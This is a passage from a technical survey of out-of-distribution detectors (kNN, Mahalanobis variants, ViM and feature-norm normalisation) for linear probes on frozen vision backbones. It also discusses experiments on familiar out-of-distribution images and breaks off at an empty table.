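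It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term. IBProbit also learns different mean weights, which could improve detection on their own, and Marković and colleagues describe the MSP results as only indirect evidence that the term is informative. One of their tuning experiments gives some further support for the term. When a different selection rule chose the lowest q in the search range, which allows Σ to shrink much further, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers tripled. Changing q also affects the mean weights, so this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of s(z).

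## Detectors that use the frozen features

A feature-based score is computed directly from z, so it can change even when every logit stays the same. These detectors compare a new image's features with the ID training features, which the user has already computed to train the probe. According to Miyai and colleagues, large pretrained backbones make this possible because their features already distinguish individual images without any decision boundaries between ID classes.

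In the three-dimensional example, the head gave the ID image (3, 0.5, 0.2) and the outlier (3, 0.5, 4) the same logits. We can calculate feature-based scores for both if we assume that the ID image lies at the mean of its class, the other class has its mean at (0.5, 3, 0.2), and both classes have the same number of training images. We also assume that features within each class vary independently along the three axes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each.

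### Distance to the nearest training images

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector assumes the least about how ID features are distributed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every training vector by its length and store the results. For a new image, the detector normalises z in the same way, measures the distance to each of the n stored vectors and takes the k-th smallest, r_k:

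S_kNN = −r_k(z / ‖z‖)

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on directions. After normalisation, the outlier in the example lies 0.83 from the ID image, an angle of 49 degrees. If training images cluster around the ID image, r_k is close to 0 for the ID image and about 0.83 for the outlier.

With k = 1, a single mislabelled or odd training image could make an outlier next to it look normal, so k is usually larger. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

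Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss. ID vectors in that network were longer than OOD vectors, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. However, the detector can no longer use length, so an input with features (30, 5, 2) would get the same score as the ID image, although its feature vector is ten times as long.

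Storage grows with the training set and reaches about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet with ResNet-50 features. Most of this seems unnecessary. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, average FPR95 on the same network rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector replaces the stored vectors with one mean per class and one covariance matrix that all classes share. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, estimate them from the n labelled training images, of which n_k belong to class k:

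μ_k = (1/n_k) Σ_{i: y_i = k} z_i

Σ = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_{i: y_i = k} (z_i − μ_k)(z_i − μ_k)ᵀ

The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean, with the inverse covariance setting the units:

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k), S_MD = −min_k MD_k(z)

If u_i are the eigenvectors of Σ and λ_i the variances along them, the distance is a sum over directions:

MD_k(z) = Σ_i (u_i · (z − μ_k))² / λ_i

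Each term is a squared number of standard deviations. The outlier differs from the class mean by 3.8 along the third axis, where the standard deviation is 0.2, so it is 19 standard deviations away and its squared distance is 361. The ID image has a distance of 0.

Lee and colleagues justify the score through a link with the softmax. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ. Up to a constant, the log density of class k is then

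−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the result is a softmax classifier with weights w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k. An OOD detector needs the cancelled term because it grows as z moves away in any direction, including those that don't affect the softmax head's output.

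The argument shows that normal distributions lead to a softmax, but the converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier can also fit well on features that are far from normal. Sun and colleagues found that a standard test rejected normality for the classes in their network. There is even less reason to expect normal distributions with a linear probe, because the backbone was never trained on the probe's classes.

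The number of dimensions also affects what the distance can detect. The squared distance from a training image to its own class mean averages d, because each direction contributes 1 on average. In three dimensions, a squared distance of 361 is therefore far above the average of 3. With d = 1,024, typical ID images already have squared distances of around 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45 even if the features are exactly Gaussian. The outlier's extra 361 would still stand out, but a deviation of three standard deviations along one axis would add only 9, too little to distinguish from the normal variation.

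### The relative and the label-free form

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this kind of dilution in a network that had trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from ID images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the others, the average distances were about the same for both, but together these directions made up much of the total. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to a single normal distribution that they fit to all ID features without labels, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

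MD_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

S_RMD = −min_k [MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)]

This relative Mahalanobis distance amounts to a likelihood ratio between the closest class and the ID data as a whole. If a direction carries no information about the class, the two distributions are similar along that direction and their contributions cancel. On the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

The overall covariance Σ_0 equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means, which has rank at most K − 1. Σ⁻¹ − Σ_0⁻¹ therefore also has rank at most K − 1, and the relative score depends on at most K − 1 directions of z. For ten classes on ResNet-50, that is at most nine directions out of 2,048, so the relative distance ignores at least as many directions as the head does. In the example, the class means differ only along the first two axes, so the outlier's 361 appears in both MD_k and MD_0 and cancels,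 and the two images receive the same relative score.

On near OOD data, what the subtraction removes seems to be mostly noise. Ren and colleagues compared the two scores on frozen pretrained backbones. These are the AUROC values:

| Frozen backbone | ID task and OOD images | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 84.9% | 89.7% |
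| BiT (a large ResNet) | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| BiT | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 83.6% | 91.2% |

With a fully fine-tuned ViT, the ordinary distance was slightly better (for CIFAR-100, 94.4% against 93.1%). Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves few directions that carry no class information. A frozen backbone keeps features for many purposes, so it probably has many more such directions.

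One can also use MD_0 alone, which needs no labels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, define the score as

S_global = −(z − μ_0)ᵀ (Σ_0 + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

The small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible when there are fewer training images than dimensions. The outlier in the example again gets a distance of about 362, against 0.99 for the ID image. This form works poorly between the classes. The point (1.75, 1.75, 0.2), halfway between the two class means, has a distance of 0 and so counts as the most typical input, although no training image is near it. The class-wise distance there is 78, and the head would give both classes a probability of one half.

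Barkley and colleagues tested how much this simplicity hurts detection on 59 combinations of frozen backbone and task in vision and language. They compared the global distance with ReSCOPED, a small diffusion model trained on the ID features, which they used to judge how typical the immediate surroundings of z are. On older or smaller backbones, the better detector depended on the dataset. Both detectors improved and the difference became negligible when they moved from the small to the large DINOv3 model and from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in the language model Qwen3.

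With CIFAR-100 as the ID task and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the large DINOv3 model without labels or fine-tuning. In the table above, the best frozen backbone from 2021 reached 84.6% with labels. The detectors differ, but most of the improvement probably comes from the backbone. Barkley and colleagues first reduced all images in the CIFAR tests to 32 × 32 pixels, so those results concern unfamiliar OOD data.

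### The residual and ViM

Feature vectors from ID images usually vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along the rest. The residual score measures how much of z lies outside the main directions. In the version by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, the first step moves the origin to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the head's weights, so that the offsets drop out and the logits become W(z − o). The next step finds the D directions along which the shifted ID vectors have the largest average squared length. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the residual and its score are

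r = (z − o) − UUᵀ(z − o), S_res = −‖r‖

The squared residual weights the first D directions by 0 and all others by 1, while a Mahalanobis distance weights every direction by 1/λ_i. In the example, if the first two axes span the main subspace, the residual has length 0.2 for the ID image and 4 for the outlier.

The residual is related to the head's null space but is determined by the ID features rather than the head's weights. An earlier score, NuSA, measures the share of the feature vector's length that lies outside the null space. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% for NuSA and 97.7% for the residual on pictures of textures, using BiT trained on ImageNet as the classifier.

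Neither score takes into account which class an image resembles. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds this information by treating "OOD" as one more class, whose logit is the rescaled residual:

f_0 = α‖r‖, α = Σ_i max_k f_k(x_i) / Σ_i ‖r_i‖

The sums run over training images. The factor α gives the virtual logit the same average size as the largest real logit, because otherwise one of them would dominate the softmax. The softmax probability of the extra class indicates how OOD an image is. Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to using

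S_ViM = log Σ_k exp(f_k) − α‖r‖

The ViM score is the energy score minus the scaled residual, or virtual logit. If the ID image in the example is typical of the training set, α is 6 / 0.2 = 30. The image's virtual logit is then 6, and its ViM score is 6.007 − 6 = 0.007. The outlier has the same energy but a virtual logit of 120, so its score is about −114.

The BiT results show why the combination helps. The table gives AUROC with ImageNet as the ID task and four OOD sets, including textures and iNaturalist plants.

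| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Residual | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

The plant set had the smallest residuals of the four, so the residual contributed least there. Two head-based scores, KL matching and ReAct, did better than ViM on that set. On a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, ViM and Mahalanobis scored almost the same (96.2% and 96.0%).

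Wang and colleagues recommend setting D between a third and two thirds of d, and found that results changed little over a wide range. They used 1,000 for features with more than 1,500 dimensions and 512 otherwise. All their heads had 1,000 classes. A ten-class probe is insensitive to many more directions, so the residual should provide more information beyond its logits.

### Storage, computation and labels

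The table gives the scores for the two images in the example, where higher values mean more in-distribution. The storage column is for a CIFAR-10 probe on ResNet-50 with four bytes per number and D = 1,000.

| Detector | ID image | Outlier | What it stores | Storage | ID labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0 | −0.83 | all n training vectors | 410 MB | no |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | −361 | K means, one d × d matrix | 17 MB | yes |
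| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0.99 | K + 1 means, two d × d matrices | 34 MB | yes |
| Label-free Mahalanobis | −0.99 | −362 | one mean, one d × d matrix | 17 MB | no |
| Residual | −0.2 | −4 | the origin, D directions | 8 MB | only through the head |
| ViM | 0.007 | −114 | the same, plus α and the head | 8 MB | only through the head |

Storage also roughly indicates the computation per image, because each detector multiplies every stored number about once. For the Mahalanobis distance, this assumes that the user transforms the class means with Σ^(−1/2) in advance, so that a new image needs only one matrix multiplication and K Euclidean distances. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 features, this takes about 6 million multiplications, compared with about 2.5 billion for an exhaustive kNN search.

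Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per image for Mahalanobis, 10.3 for kNN and 7.0 for the softmax score, which includes the network's forward pass. They used an optimised search library for kNN, so this order probably reflects the software more than the methods.

### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

The best detector depends on the network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 54.7% for kNN and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found the opposite order over 44 other ImageNet networks, with 48.9% for kNN and 42.5% for Mahalanobis.

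The OOD images contribute to such disagreements. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examines 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets for ImageNet. An object from an ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the textures. Sun and colleagues used both sets, so they counted some correct acceptances as errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, from 5,879 images they checked one by one.

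Even on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance performs much better with some good networks than with others. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% for a Swin Transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy and 31.3% for a ViT with 84.5% accuracy. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If classes followed normal distributions with a shared covariance, as the method assumes, lengths within a class would vary little in a high-dimensional space. The lengths varied widely within and between classes in the Swin network but were roughly as expected in the ViT.

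In the example, the feature vector (4.5, 0.75, 0.3) points in the same direction as the ID image's vector but is 50% longer. The logits rise from (6, 1) to (9, 1.5), so the head becomes more confident, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 58 and the detector would probably reject the image. Real networks also have the reverse problem, because a very short feature vector can be closer to a class mean than those of most ID images, whose squared distance averages d. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. The detector can accept blank images for the same reason, since they tend to produce short vectors.

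Mahalanobis++ normalises all feature vectors to length one before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each new image's vector. On the Swin network, a measure of how far the class covariances deviate from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after normalisation. The table gives FPR95 over five OOD sets for all 44 networks.

| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
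| kNN | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with normalisation | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Normalisation improved the ordinary distance on 41 of the 44 networks. On NINCO, it lowered the Swin network's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The largest gain was on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where average FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Sun and colleagues had found unusually long ID vectors in a network of this type, and a detector that treats long vectors as a sign of OOD inputs will wrongly reject those ID images. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs from a training recipe that already produces vectors whose lengths need little correction. For one of them, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

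With CIFAR-100 as the ID task, normalisation lowered the average over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%. The 44 ImageNet networks had all learned the ID classes during training, so their results apply only indirectly to a frozen backbone with a new head. But normalisation takes almost no computation, and a user can inspect the lengths of the ID vectors before deciding whether to use it.

### Spectrum and intrinsic dimension

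Length is only one aspect of the shape of a feature space. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well Mahalanobis detectors work, and combined two of those properties.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension, m, which estimates how many directions the features actually use in a small neighbourhood. If points fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a radius r grows as r^m. The distances r_1 to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours therefore give the estimate

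m = −[(1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} log(r_j / r_k)]⁻¹

which Janiak and colleagues average over the dataset with k = 50. The second property is the slope s of a straight line through the logarithms of the within-class variances λ_i, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that some directions have far smaller variances than others. Since the Mahalanobis distance divides by λ_i, those directions receive very large weights, and scores can vary widely depending on how much of an image's deviation happens to fall along them.

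Across backbones, a lower product m|s| went with better detection for the ordinary, relative and label-free distances. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection, since differences of more than ten points often brought no improvement. Janiak and colleagues also tested each network with only some of its directions. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to detect OOD images well, but for a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, the best result came mainly from the low-variance directions, which a user might have discarded as noise. The relative distance helped most on backbones that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, consistent with Ren and colleagues' results on frozen backbones.

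They then tried to improve the shape by rescaling every vector:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in feature length without removing them, and negative values increase them. For each network, the method uses only ID images to compute m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2, then selects the β at the curve's most pronounced turning point. On 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, average FPR95 was 37.2% for the ordinary distance, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the selected β.

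An improvement of 0.7 points over plain normalisation is small, and the selection rule does not fully fit the explanation. A low m|s| is good across networks, but within one network the rule often picks the β with the highest m|s|. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between networks need not hold within a single network. The rule is perhaps most useful as a safeguard where normalisation does harm. On one ViT, β = 1 raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the selected β gave 35.8%.

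### Intermediate layers

All these detectors can also use features from earlier in the network. In 2018, Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score at several layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and combined the scores with weights fitted on validation samples. With house numbers as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 45.5% for the final layer alone to 8.6% for the combined score. However, when Wang and colleagues included lower layers on BiT, a larger network, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score dropped from 86.6% to 56%. Later work has mostly used the final features.

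In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether intermediate layers improve out-of-distribution detection in seven types of pretrained vision backbone, including CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised ViTs. They passed each layer's output through the network's existing final projection or classification head and used the largest class probability as the score. Single intermediate layers rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers, usually three to six including the last, helped more.

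The method chooses the layers without using OOD images. For each possible combination of layers, it averages the layers' scores for each unlabelled ID image and makes a histogram of the averages. It then picks the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, which means that ID images receive similar scores. This criterion can't guarantee good separation between ID and OOD images, because a detector that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero.

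Averaging nevertheless worked well on CLIP. With ImageNet as the ID task and class names in place of a trained head, average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 45.6% to 29.0% on ViT-B/32. However, ViT-B/16's FPR95 on scene pictures from the SUN dataset rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Supervised ViTs hardly benefited from averaging, and DINOv2 benefited less reliably than CLIP. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute these differences to how the layers relate to each other. In CLIP, neighbouring layers have different features but often agree on the most probable class, whereas layers in the supervised networks are either redundant or give nearly uniform predictions until close to the end.

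These scores all come from class probabilities, so the study does not show whether distance scores would gain as much from intermediate layers. Testing this on a frozen backbone takes little extra computation, because one forward pass already produces the features of every layer. The user would have to store separate means and covariances, or training vectors, for each layer.

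## Experiments on familiar out-of-distribution images

Most tests of these detectors used networks that had learned the ID classes during training, or OOD images that the backbone was unlikely to know. In 2023, Miyai and colleagues tested linear probes on OOD images from classes that the frozen backbone did know. Probes on self-supervised backbones often gave these images high scores, although they classified ID images about as accurately as probes on supervised backbones. The effect varied a lot in size between backbones and ID tasks. Image quality may explain part of it, because the familiar images were sharp and the unfamiliar ones in the main comparison were blurred.

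### Backbones, tasks and test images

All seven backbones in the main experiments were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Miyai and colleagues chose it over larger collections because a fair comparison needs the same pretraining data for every method, and few self-supervised models trained on the larger collections were public. Four backbones are ResNet-50s, one pretrained with labels and the others with BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2. The other three are ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. One was pretrained with labels, one with DINO, and one with iBOT, a self-distillation method that also predicts hidden parts of the image.

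The backbones differ in more than their pretraining objective. The supervised ResNet-50 was trained with a modern recipe that includes heavy augmentation, such as blending two training images into one. SwAV and MoCo v2 were trained for 200 passes through ImageNet, BYOL for 300, and iBOT and DINO for 800. Because the study uses only one set of weights per method and architecture, it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the rest of the recipe.

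Miyai and colleagues trained linear heads for four ID tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Food-101. Caltech-101 and Food-101 contain ordinary photographs of objects and dishes. The CIFAR images are 32 × 32, and the researchers enlarged them to 224 × 224. They tuned the learning rate for ID accuracy and used no OOD images in training.

The familiar OOD images came from two sets of held-out ImageNet images. ImageNet-30 covers 30 classes. ImageNet-20-O, which Miyai and colleagues put together themselves, has 940 images from 20 classes, such as golf balls and teapots. They removed classes that overlapped with the ID task. For CIFAR-10, these were airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners. For CIFAR-100, only 13 of the 30 classes in ImageNet-30 remained.

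One of those 13 classes is "digital clock", but CIFAR-100 has a "clock" class, so a head that accepts these images is arguably right. This probably lowers every backbone's AUROC a little, but it cannot explain the large differences between backbones. If each class had the same number of images, removing the clocks could multiply an AUROC by at most 13/12, which would raise the lowest ImageNet-30 value in the next table from 49.2% to no more than 53.3%.

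### Similar accuracy, different detection

The table shows results with CIFAR-100 as the ID task. The last three columns give AUROC with MSP as the score, and the unfamiliar column is the average over CIFAR-10 and two sets of scene pictures.

| Backbone | ID accuracy | Unfamiliar OOD | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
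| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3% | 74.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 68.7% | 49.2% | 53.9% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.7% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 77.6% | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 76.6% | 56.6% | 64.0% |

On unfamiliar images, three of the four ResNets performed nearly equally, and the two self-supervised ViTs did slightly better than the supervised one. On ImageNet-30, AUROC varied by 31 points among the ResNets and 34 points among the ViTs. With 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, an AUROC near 75% has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of test images cannot explain gaps this large. Differences of a point or two between backbones mean little, however, especially since the study does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

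Miyai and colleagues conclude that self-supervised backbones are more vulnerable to familiar images than supervised ones. In absolute terms, the table supports this for MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO, whose AUROC was about 20 points lower on ImageNet-30 than on unfamiliar images. BYOL and SwAV did almost as well on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. They fell behind the supervised ResNet mainly because its AUROC was six points higher on ImageNet-30 than on the unfamiliar sets. The supervised ViT's AUROC was nearly 15 points higher on ImageNet-30.

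With CIFAR-10 as the ID task, the pattern was similar but the drops were smaller. On ImageNet-30, the supervised backbones reached AUROCs of 95.8% (ResNet) and 98.2% (ViT), compared with 86.0% for BYOL, 81.1% for SwAV, 69.4% for MoCo v2, 80.7% for iBOT and 80.0% for DINO. Histograms of the MSP show that supervised and self-supervised backbones gave almost the same confidence on ID images, but the self-supervised ones gave much higher confidence on ImageNet-30, so the difference in AUROC comes from the OOD images. Miyai and colleagues attribute this difference to low linear separability, meaning that self-supervised pretraining leaves images of a familiar class scattered in feature space.

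ID accuracy did not predict these results well. iBOT had the highest accuracy in the table but the second-lowest AUROC on ImageNet-30 among the seven backbones. In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues had argued that a good classifier is also good at detecting unknown classes, and Miyai and colleagues present their results as a counterexample. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, also found that higher accuracy does not always bring better detection, in this case for networks trained on the ID task itself. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but declined once advanced training recipes raised accuracy above that of the standard recipe.

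### Other head-based scores

MSP is the simplest score, so a better one might solve the problem. Miyai and colleagues tried five other scores on three of the ResNets, and also replaced the linear head with a three-layer network. These are the AUROC values for CIFAR-100 as the ID task and ImageNet-30 as OOD data:

| Score | Supervised | SwAV | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.0% | 71.7% | 49.2% |
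| MaxLogit | 89.1% | 74.1% | 35.8% |
| Energy | 90.4% | 73.8% | 34.9% |
| ReAct | 91.2% | 77.2% | 41.0% |
| GradNorm | 82.5% | 64.8% | 17.2% |
| DICE | 98.7% | 96.7% | 63.7% |
| MSP with a three-layer head | 72.2% | 72.0% | 49.1% |

Compared with MSP, the energy score improved detection by about ten points on the supervised backbone but worsened it by 14 points on MoCo v2, the weakest backbone. This widened the gap between the two backbones from 31 to 55 points. A user who chose a score based on results from supervised networks would therefore have picked the worse one for MoCo v2.

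An AUROC of 34.9% means that a random OOD image gets a higher energy score than a random ID image in about 65% of pairs. For GradNorm, this happens in about 83% of pairs. Miyai and colleagues do not report FPR95, but AUROC sets a lower limit for it. At every false-positive rate above FPR95, the detector accepts at least 95% of ID images, so the area under the curve is at least 0.95 × (1 − FPR95). Rearranging gives

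FPR95 ≥ 1 − AUROC / 0.95

At a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the probe on MoCo v2 must therefore accept at least 48% of the ImageNet images as ID with MSP, 63% with energy and 82% with GradNorm. The true shares are probably higher.

Reversing a score whose AUROC is far below 50%, so that images with the highest values are rejected, would help only if all OOD inputs were familiar. With CIFAR-10 as the ID task, GradNorm on MoCo v2 had an AUROC of 31.8% for ImageNet-30 but 75.3% for CIFAR-100. Reversing the score would change these to 68.2% and 24.7%, a net loss, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of input will arrive.

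The low values for MaxLogit and energy mean that the probe on MoCo v2 tends to give larger logits to ImageNet photographs than to ID images. MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, which cancels part of this effect and may explain why it did less badly. GradNorm also grows with feature size, so its even lower AUROC suggests that the ImageNet photographs have larger features too. ReAct, which caps the largest feature values, scored six points higher than energy.

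DICE had the highest AUROC on all three backbones. Its AUROC with SwAV was within two points of its AUROC with the supervised backbone, so a better head-based score solved most of the problem for SwAV. With MoCo v2 it reached only 63.7%. DICE also did worse than MSP on unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 heads with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC was about three to eight points lower, depending on the backbone.

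ODIN avoided this drawback, although Miyai and colleagues report it only for CIFAR-10 as the ID task. Its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 99.4% for the supervised ResNet, 98.4% for BYOL, 98.0% for SwAV and 87.0% for MoCo v2, and it also did better than MSP on CIFAR-100 with all four backbones. Miyai and colleagues write that probability-based and logit-based scores such as MaxLogit and ReAct all fail on familiar images, but ODIN is at least a partial exception in their table. Unusually for a head-based score, it alters each image according to derivatives of the whole backbone. Its scores may also partly reflect image quality, since all the ID images in this test were enlarged and the ImageNet images were sharp. Apart from DICE and ODIN, which had larger gains, KL matching was the only one of these scores to improve on MSP for MoCo v2 (73.5% against 69.4%), and it was worse than MSP on the other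 three backbones.

The three-layer head narrowed the gaps mainly by making the supervised backbone worse. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the supervised ResNet and MoCo v2 fell from 26 to 12 points, but the supervised AUROC dropped from 95.8% to 84.8% while MoCo v2 rose only from 69.4% to 73.2%. More flexible decision boundaries between the ID classes evidently do not stop the head from confidently assigning the rest of the feature space to those classes. kNN and other feature-based detectors separated the same images almost perfectly, so the frozen features do contain information that these scores miss.

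### CLIP and OpenCLIP

Miyai and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, using a trained linear head instead of class names. They also tested OpenCLIP, an open counterpart trained on about two billion image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million. The table shows AUROC with MSP for ViT-B/16 backbones, with CIFAR-100 as the ID task.

| Backbone | ID accuracy | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O | iNaturalist | Places | SUN |
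|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 80.3% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| CLIP | 82.4% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 83.1% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 73.1% |

Both image-text backbones had higher ID accuracy than the supervised one but lower AUROC on all five OOD sets. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP did even worse with CIFAR-10 as the ID task. Its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 61.1%, compared with 95.8% for the supervised ResNet. The difference was smaller with Caltech-101 as the ID task, at 86.4% compared with 97.5% on ImageNet-20-O.

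It is less clear whether familiarity caused these results. Miyai and colleagues assume CLIP was trained on images like those in all five OOD sets, but they did not measure the overlap with its training data. OpenAI has not released that data, but the researchers could have searched OpenCLIP's, which was public at the time. The CLIP experiments also include no unfamiliar images for comparison, so a probe on CLIP might be worse at OOD detection with MSP whether or not the images are familiar.

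OpenCLIP's AUROC was between 5 and 12 points higher than CLIP's, even though OpenCLIP was trained on five times as many image-text pairs and is presumably familiar with more of the test images. This is weak evidence that a larger pretraining set doesn't necessarily make a probe worse at rejecting familiar inputs, because the two models' training data also differ in other ways.

### Sharp familiar images and blurred unfamiliar ones

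The unfamiliar OOD sets in the main experiments are all enlarged 32 × 32 pictures, while the familiar sets are sharp photographs, so familiarity and image quality vary together. On the CIFAR tasks the ID images are also blurred, so only the unfamiliar OOD images match them in quality.

This mismatch could make the images easier or harder to detect. If a backbone maps sharp photographs to a different part of feature space where the head's confidence is low, the probe will reject them without using any information about their classes. But fine detail might also produce larger features and therefore larger logits, so the probe would accept them. The supervised results would fit the first possibility and the MoCo v2 results the second. The CIFAR results on ImageNet images are not enough on their own to determine how much of the gap is due to familiar classes.

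In an additional test, Miyai and colleagues used photographs from iNaturalist and SUN that look like ImageNet images but show none of its classes. The table gives AUROC for MSP with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) task, with the difference from the supervised backbone in brackets.

| ResNet-50 backbone | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
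| BYOL | 86.0% (−9.8) | 83.6% (−3.7) | 88.4% (−1.5) |
| SwAV | 81.1% (−14.7) | 87.5% (+0.1) | 88.7% (−1.2) |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% (−26.4) | 73.8% (−13.5) | 78.7% (−11.2) |

If sharpness alone had caused the gaps, they should have been about as large on these photographs as on ImageNet-30. But the gap for SwAV nearly disappeared, which is good evidence that the classes matter. SwAV scored six to eight points higher than on ImageNet-30, and the supervised backbone scored six to eight points lower. BYOL's average AUROC was about the same as on ImageNet-30, so its gap narrowed only because the supervised backbone lost its advantage on known classes.

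MoCo v2 remained more than 11 points behind the supervised backbone on both sets. The gap averages about 2.5 points on blurred images, 12 on sharp photographs without ImageNet classes, and 26 on ImageNet-30. Roughly ten of the 26 points appear with sharp, natural-looking photographs of any kind, and another 14 appear only with ImageNet classes. These estimates are uncertain because the sets also differ in content. The iNaturalist photographs show plants and the SUN photographs show scenes, while ImageNet-30 mostly shows objects. A street or harbour scene may also contain a car or ship, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

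This control covers only the ResNets and only CIFAR-10. It leaves open what happened with iBOT and DINO, which suffered the largest losses on CIFAR-100. The Food-101 and Caltech-101 tasks provide some evidence, because their ID images are sharp too. The comparison between ID and familiar OOD images then no longer involves enlarged pictures on one side. These are the AUROC values with MSP on ImageNet-30 for Food-101 and CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-20-O for Caltech-101:

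| Backbone | Food-101 (sharp) | Caltech-101 (sharp) | CIFAR-100 (enlarged) |
|---|---|---|---|
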